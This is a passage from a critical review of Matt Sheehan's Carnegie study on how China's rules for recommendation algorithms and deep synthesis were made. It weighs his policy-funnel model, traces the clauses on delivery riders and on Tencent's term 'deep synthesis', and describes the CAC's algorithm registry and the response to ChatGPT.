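# Matt Sheehan's "Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations"

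## What does the report claim, and how does it reach its conclusions?

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan examines how China came to adopt its first two binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington where Sheehan is a senior fellow, published the study on 27 February 2024. Much of his material is in Chinese, which he reads. According to his Carnegie biography, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a news correspondent.

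The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted both rules. One covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects the posts, news stories, products or delivery jobs an app shows each person. The other covers "deep synthesis", a Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. In 2023 the CAC added a rule on generative AI services for the public, such as chatbots.

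| Rule | Draft published | Final version signed or issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

Sheehan planned three papers on these rules. The first, *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (July 2023), was an overview. The 2024 study covers recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis in depth but has only a few paragraphs on generative AI, because the third paper was to cover the debates behind the 2023 measures. That paper does not seem to have appeared. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page featured the 2024 study but no successor in December 2026, and Sheehan's website, *About Matt*, lists the study first among his favourite work but doesn't list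 a sequel. The nearest substitute is a short passage in Singer and Sheehan (2025), *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, which surveys Chinese AI policy from 2017 onwards.

### The thesis

Sheehan argues that mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies have played the key role in shaping China's AI rules. He says top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party sometimes give general guidance but "have not been the key players". He disagrees with the many people outside China who assume that Xi Jinping and a few other party leaders dictate the rules.

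Sheehan argues that the push for both rules came from inside the party-state (the party and the government taken together), where officials had long worried about who controls what people see online. Control of content stayed central to both texts, but outsiders shaped much of the rest by widening the scope, changing the vocabulary and adding duties that had little to do with content. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) adopts this thesis almost unchanged, describing a central government that relies on a pipeline of experts for the details.

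In the 2023 overview, Sheehan argues that Xi did not personally intervene in the AI rules. Xi has intervened in other matters. He gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring, and he decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group. Sheehan finds no similar signs in the case of the AI rules. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but have not done so here, and the texts lack the hard-line, uncompromising quality that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions.

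State media didn't credit Xi with the regulations, which is decent evidence that he stayed out of the drafting, since newspapers that routinely credit him had every reason to do so here. The argument from tone is weaker because it assumes that Xi would not have approved of a moderate text, which is close to the point in dispute. Xi could also have stayed out of the drafting and still held a great deal of power. Sheehan calls him the "ultimate backstop" and says that no decision will directly contradict his expressed wishes. If officials anticipate those wishes well enough, Xi never has to step in, and a researcher would find no intervention to point to.

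In their later paper, Singer and Sheehan give leaders and the economy more weight. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels behind. This need not conflict with the 2024 thesis, because leaders' confidence could determine how strict a rule is while scholars, companies and ministries determine its content. But the 2024 study gives leaders a smaller role than Sheehan now seems to think they play.

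### The policy funnel

Sheehan organises his account around the "policy funnel", his model of the four layers an issue passes through on its way to becoming a rule.

Sheehan calls the top layer "real-world roots": the economy, domestic politics, public opinion, business models and what the technology can do. Changes in these create a need for policy and limit the options. His example for generative AI is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which forced regulators to address the subject. China's growth prospects affected how much cost they would accept.

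Xi's priorities and party ideology come below that. They act as a filter that shapes what officials count as a problem and how they understand it. When Xi said in 2018 that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, he gave officials a goal and left them to work out what it meant.

Another layer is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. Sheehan considers this layer the most complex and often the most consequential. Hardly anyone there proposes what the leadership has ruled out, but he found the discussion of AI unusually open. He suggests in the 2023 paper that this is because the questions are technical and new, and ministries and state-owned firms have not yet spent decades defending positions on them.

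The bottom layer holds the party and state bureaucracies, which turn proposals into legal text.

Sheehan warns against taking his layered model literally. He writes that issues "pinball" back and forth between the layers and that the process is often ad hoc. He says the worry about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) never went through much ideological analysis, so one of his two cases more or less skipped a layer. If the layers can come in any order and have any amount of influence, the model will fit almost every regulatory history, so it is more useful as a list of places to look for a regulation's origins.

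Sheehan puts the party's Central Committee, one of its highest bodies, in the bureaucratic layer with the ministries rather than beside Xi, and this choice matters for his thesis. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued a five-year outline for legal work that called for action on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had got its own topics onto the list, but someone who thinks of the Central Committee as top leadership will read it as an order from above. The CAC had set experts to work on both topics in 2019. That early interest supports Sheehan's reading but does not establish that the CAC was behind the entry in the outline.

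### How the CAC drafts a rule

The CAC dates from 2014 and belongs to both the party and the government. Its central job has always been to police online content, though it has expanded into cybersecurity and data policy. According to Sheehan, it has plenty of power and experience in that field but less in-house knowledge of the technical and legal side of AI, which gives outsiders a chance to influence its AI rules.

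One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes the lead on a draft. The finished text does not name the bureau, so Sheehan infers it from the address for public comments, which points to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law for the recommendation and deep synthesis rules and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau for the draft on generative AI. The choice of bureau matters because bureau heads have their own networks and may prefer either lawyers or engineers. A single rule may involve more than a hundred experts. Most offer ideas or comments, but the CAC asks some to write parts of the text and sometimes sets up a formal drafting group.

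The lead bureau then sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus, and after that to other ministries and agencies. The CAC publishes the draft for public comment, and officials revise it and circulate it to the ministries again. Several agencies often sign the final version, which commits them to it and helps with enforcement. The order of the signatures also indicates their rank. Singer and Sheehan note that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the generative AI measures second, after the CAC.

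Much of this happens in private, and Sheehan says only that both rules appear to have followed the procedure. The official order attached to the recommendation rules is consistent with this. Public comment closed on 26 September 2021, a CAC meeting adopted the text on 16 November, and the order, dated 31 December, records the agreement of three other agencies. The seven weeks between the end of comments and adoption were enough time for a second round with the ministries, but the order doesn't show what anyone asked for in it.

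### Reverse engineering

Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He starts from the final text of a rule, breaks it into terms, concepts and duties, and traces each one back to find where it first appeared and who was promoting it.

The ban on monopolistic use of algorithms is a small example that readers can check in English. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), from a translation project at Stanford University, contains no such ban, and the CAC was the only agency behind the draft. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the final version as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Its new Article 15 bars companies from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other online services, disrupt them, or commit "monopolistic or improper competition acts".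 By then the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's top antitrust authority, had co-signed the rules. SAMR was campaigning against the big platform companies at the time, and Sheehan infers that it most likely asked for the clause while the CAC was seeking its support. Graham Webster had already linked the clause to SAMR in January 2022, in the summary of changes published with the translation.

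Competition was not an entirely new subject in the final rules. Article 13 of the DigiChina draft already forbade companies to manipulate what users see for the sake of "self-preferencing" or "improper competition". The final version drops those words from the corresponding article and puts the wider ban in a separate Article 15. Under the draft, the CAC and its local offices would have punished violations of Article 13 themselves, with fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan in serious cases. Under the final rules, whichever authority is competent, market regulators included, handles violations of Article 15 under existing law. The final rules thus removed the competition clause from the CAC's own list of penalties just as the antitrust agency became involved. Sheehan does not mention this change, but it fits his reading well.

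None of this evidence shows who asked for the clause. CAC officials could have written it unprompted, to make SAMR's signature easier to get. The explanation also depends on how far back the clause is traced. If the tracing stops at SAMR, the clause is a product of bargaining between agencies. But Sheehan says that SAMR's campaign followed Xi's pledge of "common prosperity", a drive to narrow the wealth gap, so the clause may indirectly reflect Xi's agenda.

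Comparing drafts can't explain provisions that were already in the first published draft, such as the clause protecting workers whose hours and pay are set by an algorithm. For that clause, Sheehan relies on interviews. Advisers involved in the drafting told him that a magazine article about food-delivery riders had prompted it. Testimony like this comes closest to showing a cause, but the advisers are anonymous, Sheehan doesn't say how many there were, and people who advise regulators may well favor accounts in which outsiders have influence.

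Sheehan's other evidence is relevant to narrower questions. He searches state-run newspapers for the first use of a term and treats how often it recurs as a rough measure of the party's interest. This can show when a concern emerged and how the party framed it, but not who turned it into a legal requirement. A slide deck that an industry alliance posted in 2020 documents its members' work for the CAC on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It shows what regulators could have learned from that work, but not what they used. Sheehan also reads companies' filings to the algorithm registry, the CAC's database of algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Companies made these filings after the recommendation rules took effect, so they are evidence of how companies responded, in the companies' own words, but not of where the rules came from.

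The main weakness of reverse engineering is that it starts from provisions that succeeded. If a hundred experts each pressed one idea on the CAC and three ended up in the text, Sheehan's method would identify three cases of outside influence. It would identify the same three if those were the only ideas proposed, so it cannot distinguish a political system that rejects most outside proposals from one that adopts them.

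Reading the drafts from earliest to latest would help somewhat, because it would show what was removed. The August 2021 draft prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels an app uses to sort people and choose content for them. The final version has no such ban. The draft also let users whose interests an algorithm seriously affected demand an explanation and a remedy. The final text keeps the explanation but replaces the remedy with liability "according to the law". Sheehan concentrates on additions and does not pursue these losses, though finding out who wanted the protections and who had them removed would reveal as much about influence as the origin of the monopoly clause does. Comparing drafts would still miss any proposals dropped before the first published one.

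The best defense of Sheehan is that he set out to explain particular texts. He asks why China chose these two targets and how such an odd mixture of duties ended up in the rules. Explaining why a clause is there requires the history of that clause, and a count of rejected ideas would add little. I find no fault with this defense for the individual histories.

The reply holds for the individual histories, but it gives less support to Sheehan's broader claims that the world of ideas is often the most consequential layer and that the funnel can help predict new rules, because a forecaster has to know how often proposals fail. Researchers could estimate this from rules drafted since February 2024 by listing the proposals in circulation before a text is final and then counting how many make it into the final version.

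## Why did China regulate recommendation algorithms first?

The recommendation rules grew out of a dispute over who chooses the news. China's most popular news app used software to choose stories, and party newspapers objected. Officials took five years to turn that objection into a regulation, and in the process they added requirements on pricing, competition and delivery work that have little to do with news.

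### What the rules require

The regulation never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It applies to companies in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information online. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. Because dispatching is included, food-delivery apps fall under what otherwise looks like media regulation. Sheehan sorts most of the duties into content, user rights and business practices.

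Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations", in the translation by Toner and colleagues, which in practice means promoting material that fits the party's values. Article 11 requires them to set up ways for staff to intervene manually so that front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows show suitable material. Apps that carry news also need a licence and may carry only news from state-approved outlets.

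Users gain the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to delete the tags an app has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's interests, the company must explain it. Article 21 forbids companies to charge people unreasonably different prices based on their buying habits. Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that hand out orders, calculate pay and set hours.

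The regulation sets fines for breaching some duties but not others. A company that doesn't let users turn off recommendations, and then refuses to correct this, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The duties on mainstream values, hot-search lists, prices and workers carry no specific fine, and under Article 32 the authorities handle breaches using other laws and rules. The lack of a fine hardly mattered for the content duties, because the CAC had already shown that it could punish a news app without these rules.

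### The trouble with Toutiao

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. Toutiao gathers stories from many sources and shows each reader the ones its software predicts they will want. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China.

In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He said he didn't want to teach readers values and rejected the idea that the app needed an editor-in-chief. This was a politically risky position, because Xi Jinping had recently demanded that official media serve the party and bear its surname. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, responded to Zhang in an editorial. Without naming his app, it argued that editors-in-chief were needed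 even more in an age of algorithms.

Criticism in the state media grew through the spring and summer of 2017. From 18 to 20 September, the newspaper's website published an attack each day. The first article blamed algorithms for the spread of vulgar content and again called for an editor-in-chief. The second criticized "information cocoons", in which readers never come across other points of view. The third covered copyright and called on companies to discipline themselves and the government to improve its regulations.

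In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers and lectured them for spreading vulgar content and running a news service without a permit. Two days later Toutiao closed its channel for social news and made a "New Era Channel", named after one of Xi's political slogans, the default feed. ByteDance also tried to be more open, and in January 2018 it held an event where a senior engineer explained how the app worked. But in April the CAC still ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised in public and promised to bring the company's recommendations into line with national values.

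Officials also had complaints that regulators in any country might share. In March 2018 the state broadcaster accused Toutiao of showing dubious medical advertisements, two years after a student died following a treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. Sheehan still thinks the main motive was control over what gets promoted, and the finished rules support his view. They contain no article on medical advertising or copyright, while Article 11 covers front pages and hot-search lists in detail.

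Since 1949 the party has largely decided which stories get prominence. Private newspapers and then websites tested that power, but officials could still hold responsible whoever had decided to feature a given story. Toutiao troubled the party more because an algorithm, not a person, made that decision. The app also showed every reader something different, which left officials without a common front page to supervise.

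Sheehan's explanation needs a small qualification, because officials could easily find people to blame. They summoned the managers, and the founder apologised. But they had no one inside the company who would make the right choice before a story spread. The 2021 rules address this in Article 7, which gives the company "primary responsibility" for the security of its algorithms, and Article 11, which restores human intervention in the most visible parts of the app. Together, these articles require something close to an editor-in-chief, which Zhang had said he didn't need.

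### From punishment to regulation

A download ban punishes one company but gives the others little guidance. In early 2019 the CAC turned to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that links companies, universities and government, and had it set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee with two research institutions. The committee covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content, and held workshops with academics and the leading platforms.

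The committee began its work on recommendation algorithms with a voluntary pledge. Companies that signed it promised to keep personal data safe, let people make their own choices and promote a "positive and healthy online culture". Committee members then drafted technical requirements for algorithms that recommend news and financial information. By 2020 the alliance had based an official evaluation on the news requirements and was offering companies a certificate. Sheehan notes that such certificates give a company an idea of where regulation is heading and help it sell to government buyers, but don't give it full legal protection.

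Most of the content duties and user rights in the later rules appear in recognisable form in that pledge. As Sheehan describes it, the pledge contains nothing about workers, which fits his view that the labour clause came later and from a different source.

The CAC first attempted binding rules in December 2019, as part of a broad regulation on the "online information content ecosystem". The regulation sorted content into positive, negative and illegal, and required platforms to use personalisation to promote the positive, resist the negative and keep out the illegal. It also required platforms to intervene manually in lists of hot topics and top searches, about twenty months before the same duty appeared in the draft recommendation rules. It gave users a right to "make selections" without explaining what they could select.

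The pandemic slowed this work in the first half of 2020. The Central Committee's legal outline followed in December and included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes deep in a long list of tasks. In the 2023 overview, Sheehan identifies it as the first party document to call specifically for measures on the two technologies. The CAC published its draft recommendation rules eight months later.

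Recommendation algorithms came first mainly because the dispute over them was older. Deepfakes became a public issue in China only in February 2019, after the CAC had spent more than a year disciplining news apps. The new duties were also familiar to the CAC, since most extended controls it already exercised over websites. Calling the result China's first AI regulation is accurate but a little misleading, because the officials who started the process were regulating the media.

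### How delivery riders got into the rules

None of this explains Article 20. The CAC's business is online content, and the hours of food-delivery riders are a long way from that.

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food by scooter or electric bike, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set deadlines and pay. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zheng Guanghuai of Central China Normal University, had been surveying the riders for years. (Sheehan places Sun at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate institution, and spells Zheng's given name "Guanghai".) Their work drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who treats algorithms as part of culture.

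On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") brought this research to a mass audience in a long article by the reporter Lai Youxuan, *外卖骑手，困在系统里*. Much of it is about the shrinking time limits for deliveries. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalls that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by running red lights and riding against the traffic. One told the magazine that he had seen a bus kill another rider at a junction and had not stopped because his own order was late.

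The article spread quickly. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), an English translation by a left-wing journal, reports 3.16 million views through the original link on the social network Weibo alone. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators dismissed both as cosmetic changes that moved the burden onto customers. State media joined the criticism, and a leading television anchor called for more government oversight of the industry.

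The government responded the next summer. On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidance on riders that required platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August.

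Sheehan's account is slightly confusing here because he discusses Article 20 among the changes between the draft and the final version, but the clause is already in the DigiChina draft, as Article 17. The final version added the explicit mention of pay and rest. The earlier date doesn't weaken his argument, since it means the clause appeared within a year of the article's publication.

This is the best-supported causal claim in the study. Advisers involved in the drafting said the *Renwu* article and the outcry were the spark, the dates fit, and an internet regulator had no obvious reason of its own to write a labour clause. Sheehan adds a plausible motive: the CAC monitors and censors online discussion, so it notices public anger early and responds quickly.

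It remains uncertain how the magazine article led to the regulation. The draft clause covers the assignment of orders and the calculation of pay, the two things the State Council had singled out seven weeks earlier, so the CAC's drafters may have been carrying out the State Council's instruction. The article could still have prompted the clause, because the State Council was presumably reacting to the same outcry, but the decisive step would then have come from the top of the government. That would fit less well with Sheehan's general thesis about mid-level officials, and the advisers' testimony doesn't rule this out.

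Riders who pressed their own case fared much worse than the journalists. Strikes had been increasing for years before the article, and police often detained the leaders. In February 2021 Chen Guojiang, who led an alliance of several thousand riders, published a video accusing Ele.me of withholding promised holiday bonuses. Half a million people watched it and the company apologised. A week later police raided the apartment Chen shared with other riders, and the authorities charged him with "picking quarrels", as SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021) recounts. In Sheehan's view, the party-state routinely arrests people who organise without permission and then makes policy to address their grievances. The strikes may well have helped persuade officials that they needed to address the riders' complaints. But advisers to a regulator can cite a magazine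 article much more easily than a strike, so their testimony probably understates the riders' contribution.

### What changed for riders

Sheehan had little evidence on whether regulation improved conditions for delivery workers, and did not claim otherwise. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its algorithm registry filing that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But Sheehan also mentions anecdotal evidence that the work was still gruelling and precarious. *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a study by the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, described regulation since 2021 as late and the companies' response as passive.

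In August 2025, more than three years after Article 20 took effect, Meituan had not yet abolished fines for lateness for its crowdsourced riders, but promised to do so by the end of the year. These fines were a large part of the pressure that *Renwu* had described. TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025) reports that the company had tested a replacement in 22 cities, where riders gain points for punctual deliveries and lose points for late ones. Riders also had new grievances. Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025) reports that in March 2025, Meituan riders in Guang'an, Sichuan province, protested against a feature that made them deliver to several places within a single order.

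More changed in 2026. One rider told China Daily, a state newspaper, that he used to get up to 12 orders at a time and now gets six or seven, and that penalties for lateness had ended early in the year. At a meeting with officials from Beijing and Shanghai on 13 August, Meituan, Taobao and JD announced that they would stop counting the time riders spend at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). The measure began as a local trial. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that Meituan has held 11 rounds of disclosure on how it assigns riders' orders and sets their pay. It also reports that an injury insurance scheme for platform workers, which riders do not pay for, had enrolled 34.59 million people by the end of July.

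Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies or state media. They count cities, disclosures and enrolments but say little about the accidents, hours and earnings that *Renwu* wrote about. Article 20 also should not get most of the credit for the improvements, because the main ones came about four years after the rule, and other authorities had taken up the subject by then. In December 2025 the market regulator issued a recommended national standard for food delivery that includes protections for riders (Cheng, *New rules for food delivery sector*, 2025). In April 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council called for standard contracts and fair pay, and set a 2027 target for standardising labour practices (Bloomberg, *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms*, 2026). By then top leaders were putting their authority behind platform workers. Sheehan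 does not find that they did the same for Article 20.

The clause also had a legal weakness. Article 32 leaves breaches of it to be handled under other laws, and Chinese labour law is built around formal employment, which many riders do not have. The labour ministry acknowledges in its notes to draft rules on platform work, published on 8 October 2026, that existing labour law is hard to apply directly to such workers. *Caijing*'s *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) borrows *Renwu*'s phrase for its headline about 84 million workers "trapped in algorithms". The article begins with a rider who reached a shop and found that it was not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan, then rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the shop's details.

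The draft is much more specific than Article 20. A platform would have to investigate and answer within 48 hours when a worker disputes pay, hours, a performance review or a ban, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). A person would have to review any decision to ban an account or stop sending someone work. Liu Man (2026), in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？*, notes that companies could no longer base general performance targets on markedly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking. A rider who runs red lights produces very fast delivery times, and a system that learns from those times will set them as the standard for everybody. The draft also adopts the principle of the "moderate algorithm" from the agencies' July 2021 guidance. Sheehan's method would therefore trace this part of the draft to that guidance, which responded to riders' conditions,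 and not to the recommendation rules.

Some platforms acted before the text was final. By 10 November, according to Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026), 18 large companies in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcels had completed consultations on their labour rules and algorithms and signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. But analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) expect financial pressure and weak enforcement to limit the draft's effect.

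Some independent evidence from ride-hailing supports their caution. Article 20 covers ride-hailing apps too, because they also dispatch workers by algorithm. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, interviewed ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four Chinese cities. The researchers found that drivers commonly "nurse" their accounts, working in whatever way they think will keep the platform sending them good orders, and that drivers' income does not keep pace with the effort. They also found a gap between the official rules and what platforms do. If the labour ministry adopts its draft unchanged, the CAC will lead the oversight of algorithms that affect workers and will be largely responsible for closing that gap.

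## How did a worry about deepfakes become the basis for regulating generative AI?

The CAC's second AI rule also began with a worry about online content, this time fake video. By the time the agency signed it in November 2022, the rule covered text as well as pictures and sound, so it already applied to chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The scope had widened some time after 2020, and Sheehan suspects that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, played a part.

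### From face swaps to fake news

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit poster who, in late 2017, used AI to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. Deepfakes became famous in China in February 2019, when someone calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and people argued over copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down within two days and apologised.

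In April 2019 a subcommittee of China's legislature, which was revising the civil code, announced a proposed ban on using "information technology fabrication" to violate a person's "likeness rights". Its members said some ministries had asked them to deal with face-swapping. Sheehan cites this as an example of how quickly the party-state reacts to online discussion. The proposal did come quickly, but he dates its formal adoption to June 2019, and the legislature did not pass the finished Civil Code until May 2020.

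The face-swapping app Zao came out in August 2019 and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Newspapers warned about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director whether the agency would regulate it. That November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audiovisual services. The rules banned using deep learning, the technique behind deepfakes, to create or spread fake news, and required a conspicuous label on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks they were probably a rushed response to Zao. They left it unclear which apps were covered and how companies should label this content.

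The order of events does not quite fit Sheehan's claim that both of China's first AI rules started from the party-state's concern about content. The early complaints about deepfakes came from the public and were mostly about likeness, copyright and privacy. Regulators took up fake news only in the November rules, and the Central Committee's outline of December 2020 then put deepfakes on the agenda for a fuller regulation.

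### What the deep synthesis rules require

In the draft the CAC published in January 2022, the term "deep synthesis" had replaced "deepfake," which appeared only in an accompanying article.

Some of the duties are broad and political, such as keeping to the "correct political direction", while others are more practical. Companies may not produce or spread fake news, and they must review what users type in and what the system produces, by software or by hand. If a tool edits someone's face or other biometric features, the company must remind the user to get that person's consent. Companies must also conduct or commission security assessments of such tools and of any that might produce content touching on national security or the "nation's image".

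The rules require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires an unobtrusive one on everything the system generates, and Article 17 requires a prominent one where the public might be confused or misled, as Zou and Zhang (2025) explain in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide the labels. The rules don't define what might confuse the public, and a broad reading could cover a lot of ordinary use. Regulators have since added some detail in separate measures, in force since September 2025, which require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, according to Singer and Sheehan.

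### Did Tencent rename the problem?

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and some very successful games, so it had many uses for AI-generated media and good reason to fear a broad crackdown on deepfakes. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the commercial prospects of AI-generated content. The researchers called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for the whole field and proposed the neutral name "deep synthesis". They described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. They acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but argued that the technology would not destroy truth in society and that governments should not hurry to regulate it.

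Sheehan's evidence for Tencent's influence is mostly timing. He found no use of "deep synthesis" in state media before the report. The term became somewhat more common over the next eighteen months, then appeared in the title of the CAC's draft. He admits that how it got there "remains a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy discussions. The summary of his study makes a stronger claim, crediting technology companies with "successfully nudging regulators away" from the older word.

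Tencent very likely popularised the term "deep synthesis", since nobody has produced an earlier source for it in the policy debate, but its influence on the CAC's choice of the term is less certain. Sheehan cites no one who remembers why the term was chosen, whereas advisers told him why the clause on delivery riders was included. The CAC may also have had its own reasons for choosing a neutral term, since a rule about synthesis avoids arguments over whether a given video is deceptive enough to count as a deepfake.

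Even if Tencent did supply the name, it didn't get the policy it wanted. Its researchers had asked for patience, but twenty months later the CAC proposed to review and label the whole industry's output. Sheehan suggests their report may even have backfired. Officials had mainly been thinking about face swaps, but Tencent's researchers drew attention to many other kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology was. The CAC's definition then covered AI-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan leaves open whether the CAC had already planned a wide definition.

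Any backfire probably did Tencent little harm. The company now runs its own chatbot, so the inclusion of text does affect it. But the CAC wrote a separate regulation for generative AI after ChatGPT appeared, and it would hardly have left chatbots unregulated even if the earlier rule had mentioned only video.

### The algorithm registry

Sheehan considers the algorithm registry the most consequential part of the two rules, although few people noticed it at the time. The recommendation rules created it, and the deep synthesis rules extended it to firms that supply the underlying technology to others. Companies must file within ten working days of launching a service.

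*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) examines the filing instructions and the published entries. A company submits its business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, a security self-assessment, and details of the product, including its monthly active users. The CAC has a different template for each type of algorithm. According to its user manual, which Sheehan examined, the agency also asks which datasets trained the algorithm and whether the input includes biometric or identity data.

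The public sees much less than the regulator does. The CAC releases batches of Word files that list the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and a filing number. Companies also publish a short, non-technical description of how the algorithm works. The CAC keeps the datasets and the self-assessment private, citing trade secrets.

The CAC may not have been able to do much with this information at first. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting at which officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. Pi and colleagues are still unsure whether the authorities can check everything that companies now submit.

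Sheehan suggests two possible sources for the idea of an algorithm registry. One is the legal scholar Liu Deliang. In 2016, after a student's death was linked to an advertisement on Baidu, Liu called for a registry that would include Baidu's search engine. He argued that without one, nobody could tell whether the company had tampered with its results for money. This is the earliest public proposal Sheehan found, but that is weak evidence of influence, and he shows no link between Liu and the CAC's draft five years later.

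The other candidate is New York City, where the mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. One entry in the resulting directory describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' progress with predictions. One expert mentioned the directory during the CAC's consultations on recommendation algorithms, so the idea at least reached the CAC at the right time. But the CAC consulted perhaps a hundred experts, and one suggestion doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Sheehan points out that both registries publish a short description of each algorithm's purpose and workings, but most registries would do that.

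Sheehan's method of reverse engineering better supports a more ordinary explanation, that the CAC drew on existing Chinese practice. The test for who must file, with its "public opinion properties" and capacity for "social mobilization", already appears in the title of security assessment rules that the CAC issued in 2018. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, places those rules in a line of similar CAC requirements going back to 2017. Sheehan thinks the 2018 document was the likely model for the self-assessment. Chinese authorities also keep registries of many things, from construction projects to the colours of cars, and the CAC had started one for blockchains in 2019. Liu or New York may have suggested a registry for algorithms, but the CAC already knew how registries worked.

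The Chinese registry covers private companies' algorithms so that the government can monitor them. It leaves out the government's own algorithms, whereas New York's directory lists those used by public agencies so that residents can monitor their government. Sheehan sees this omission as typical of Chinese data and AI rules, which give citizens real protection from companies but none from the party-state. Britain's register, like New York's, covers public-sector tools. Pi and colleagues counted about eighty records in it by 2025, all searchable, though a department can still use a tool it fails to register. Angela Zhang is sceptical even about protection from companies, and thinks the generative AI measures give the Chinese public little of it.

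### What ChatGPT changed

By February 2023 Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. The deep synthesis rules nominally covered the technology, and some Chinese scholars thought that was enough. Zou and Zhang disagree, because large language models had made the risks much greater than the drafters of those rules could have expected. The CAC evidently also thought the rules were not enough, and published draft measures on generative AI in April.

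The draft was severe. It covered more than services offered to the public, held companies responsible for the truth of what their models generated, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard for training data "effectively impossible". Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

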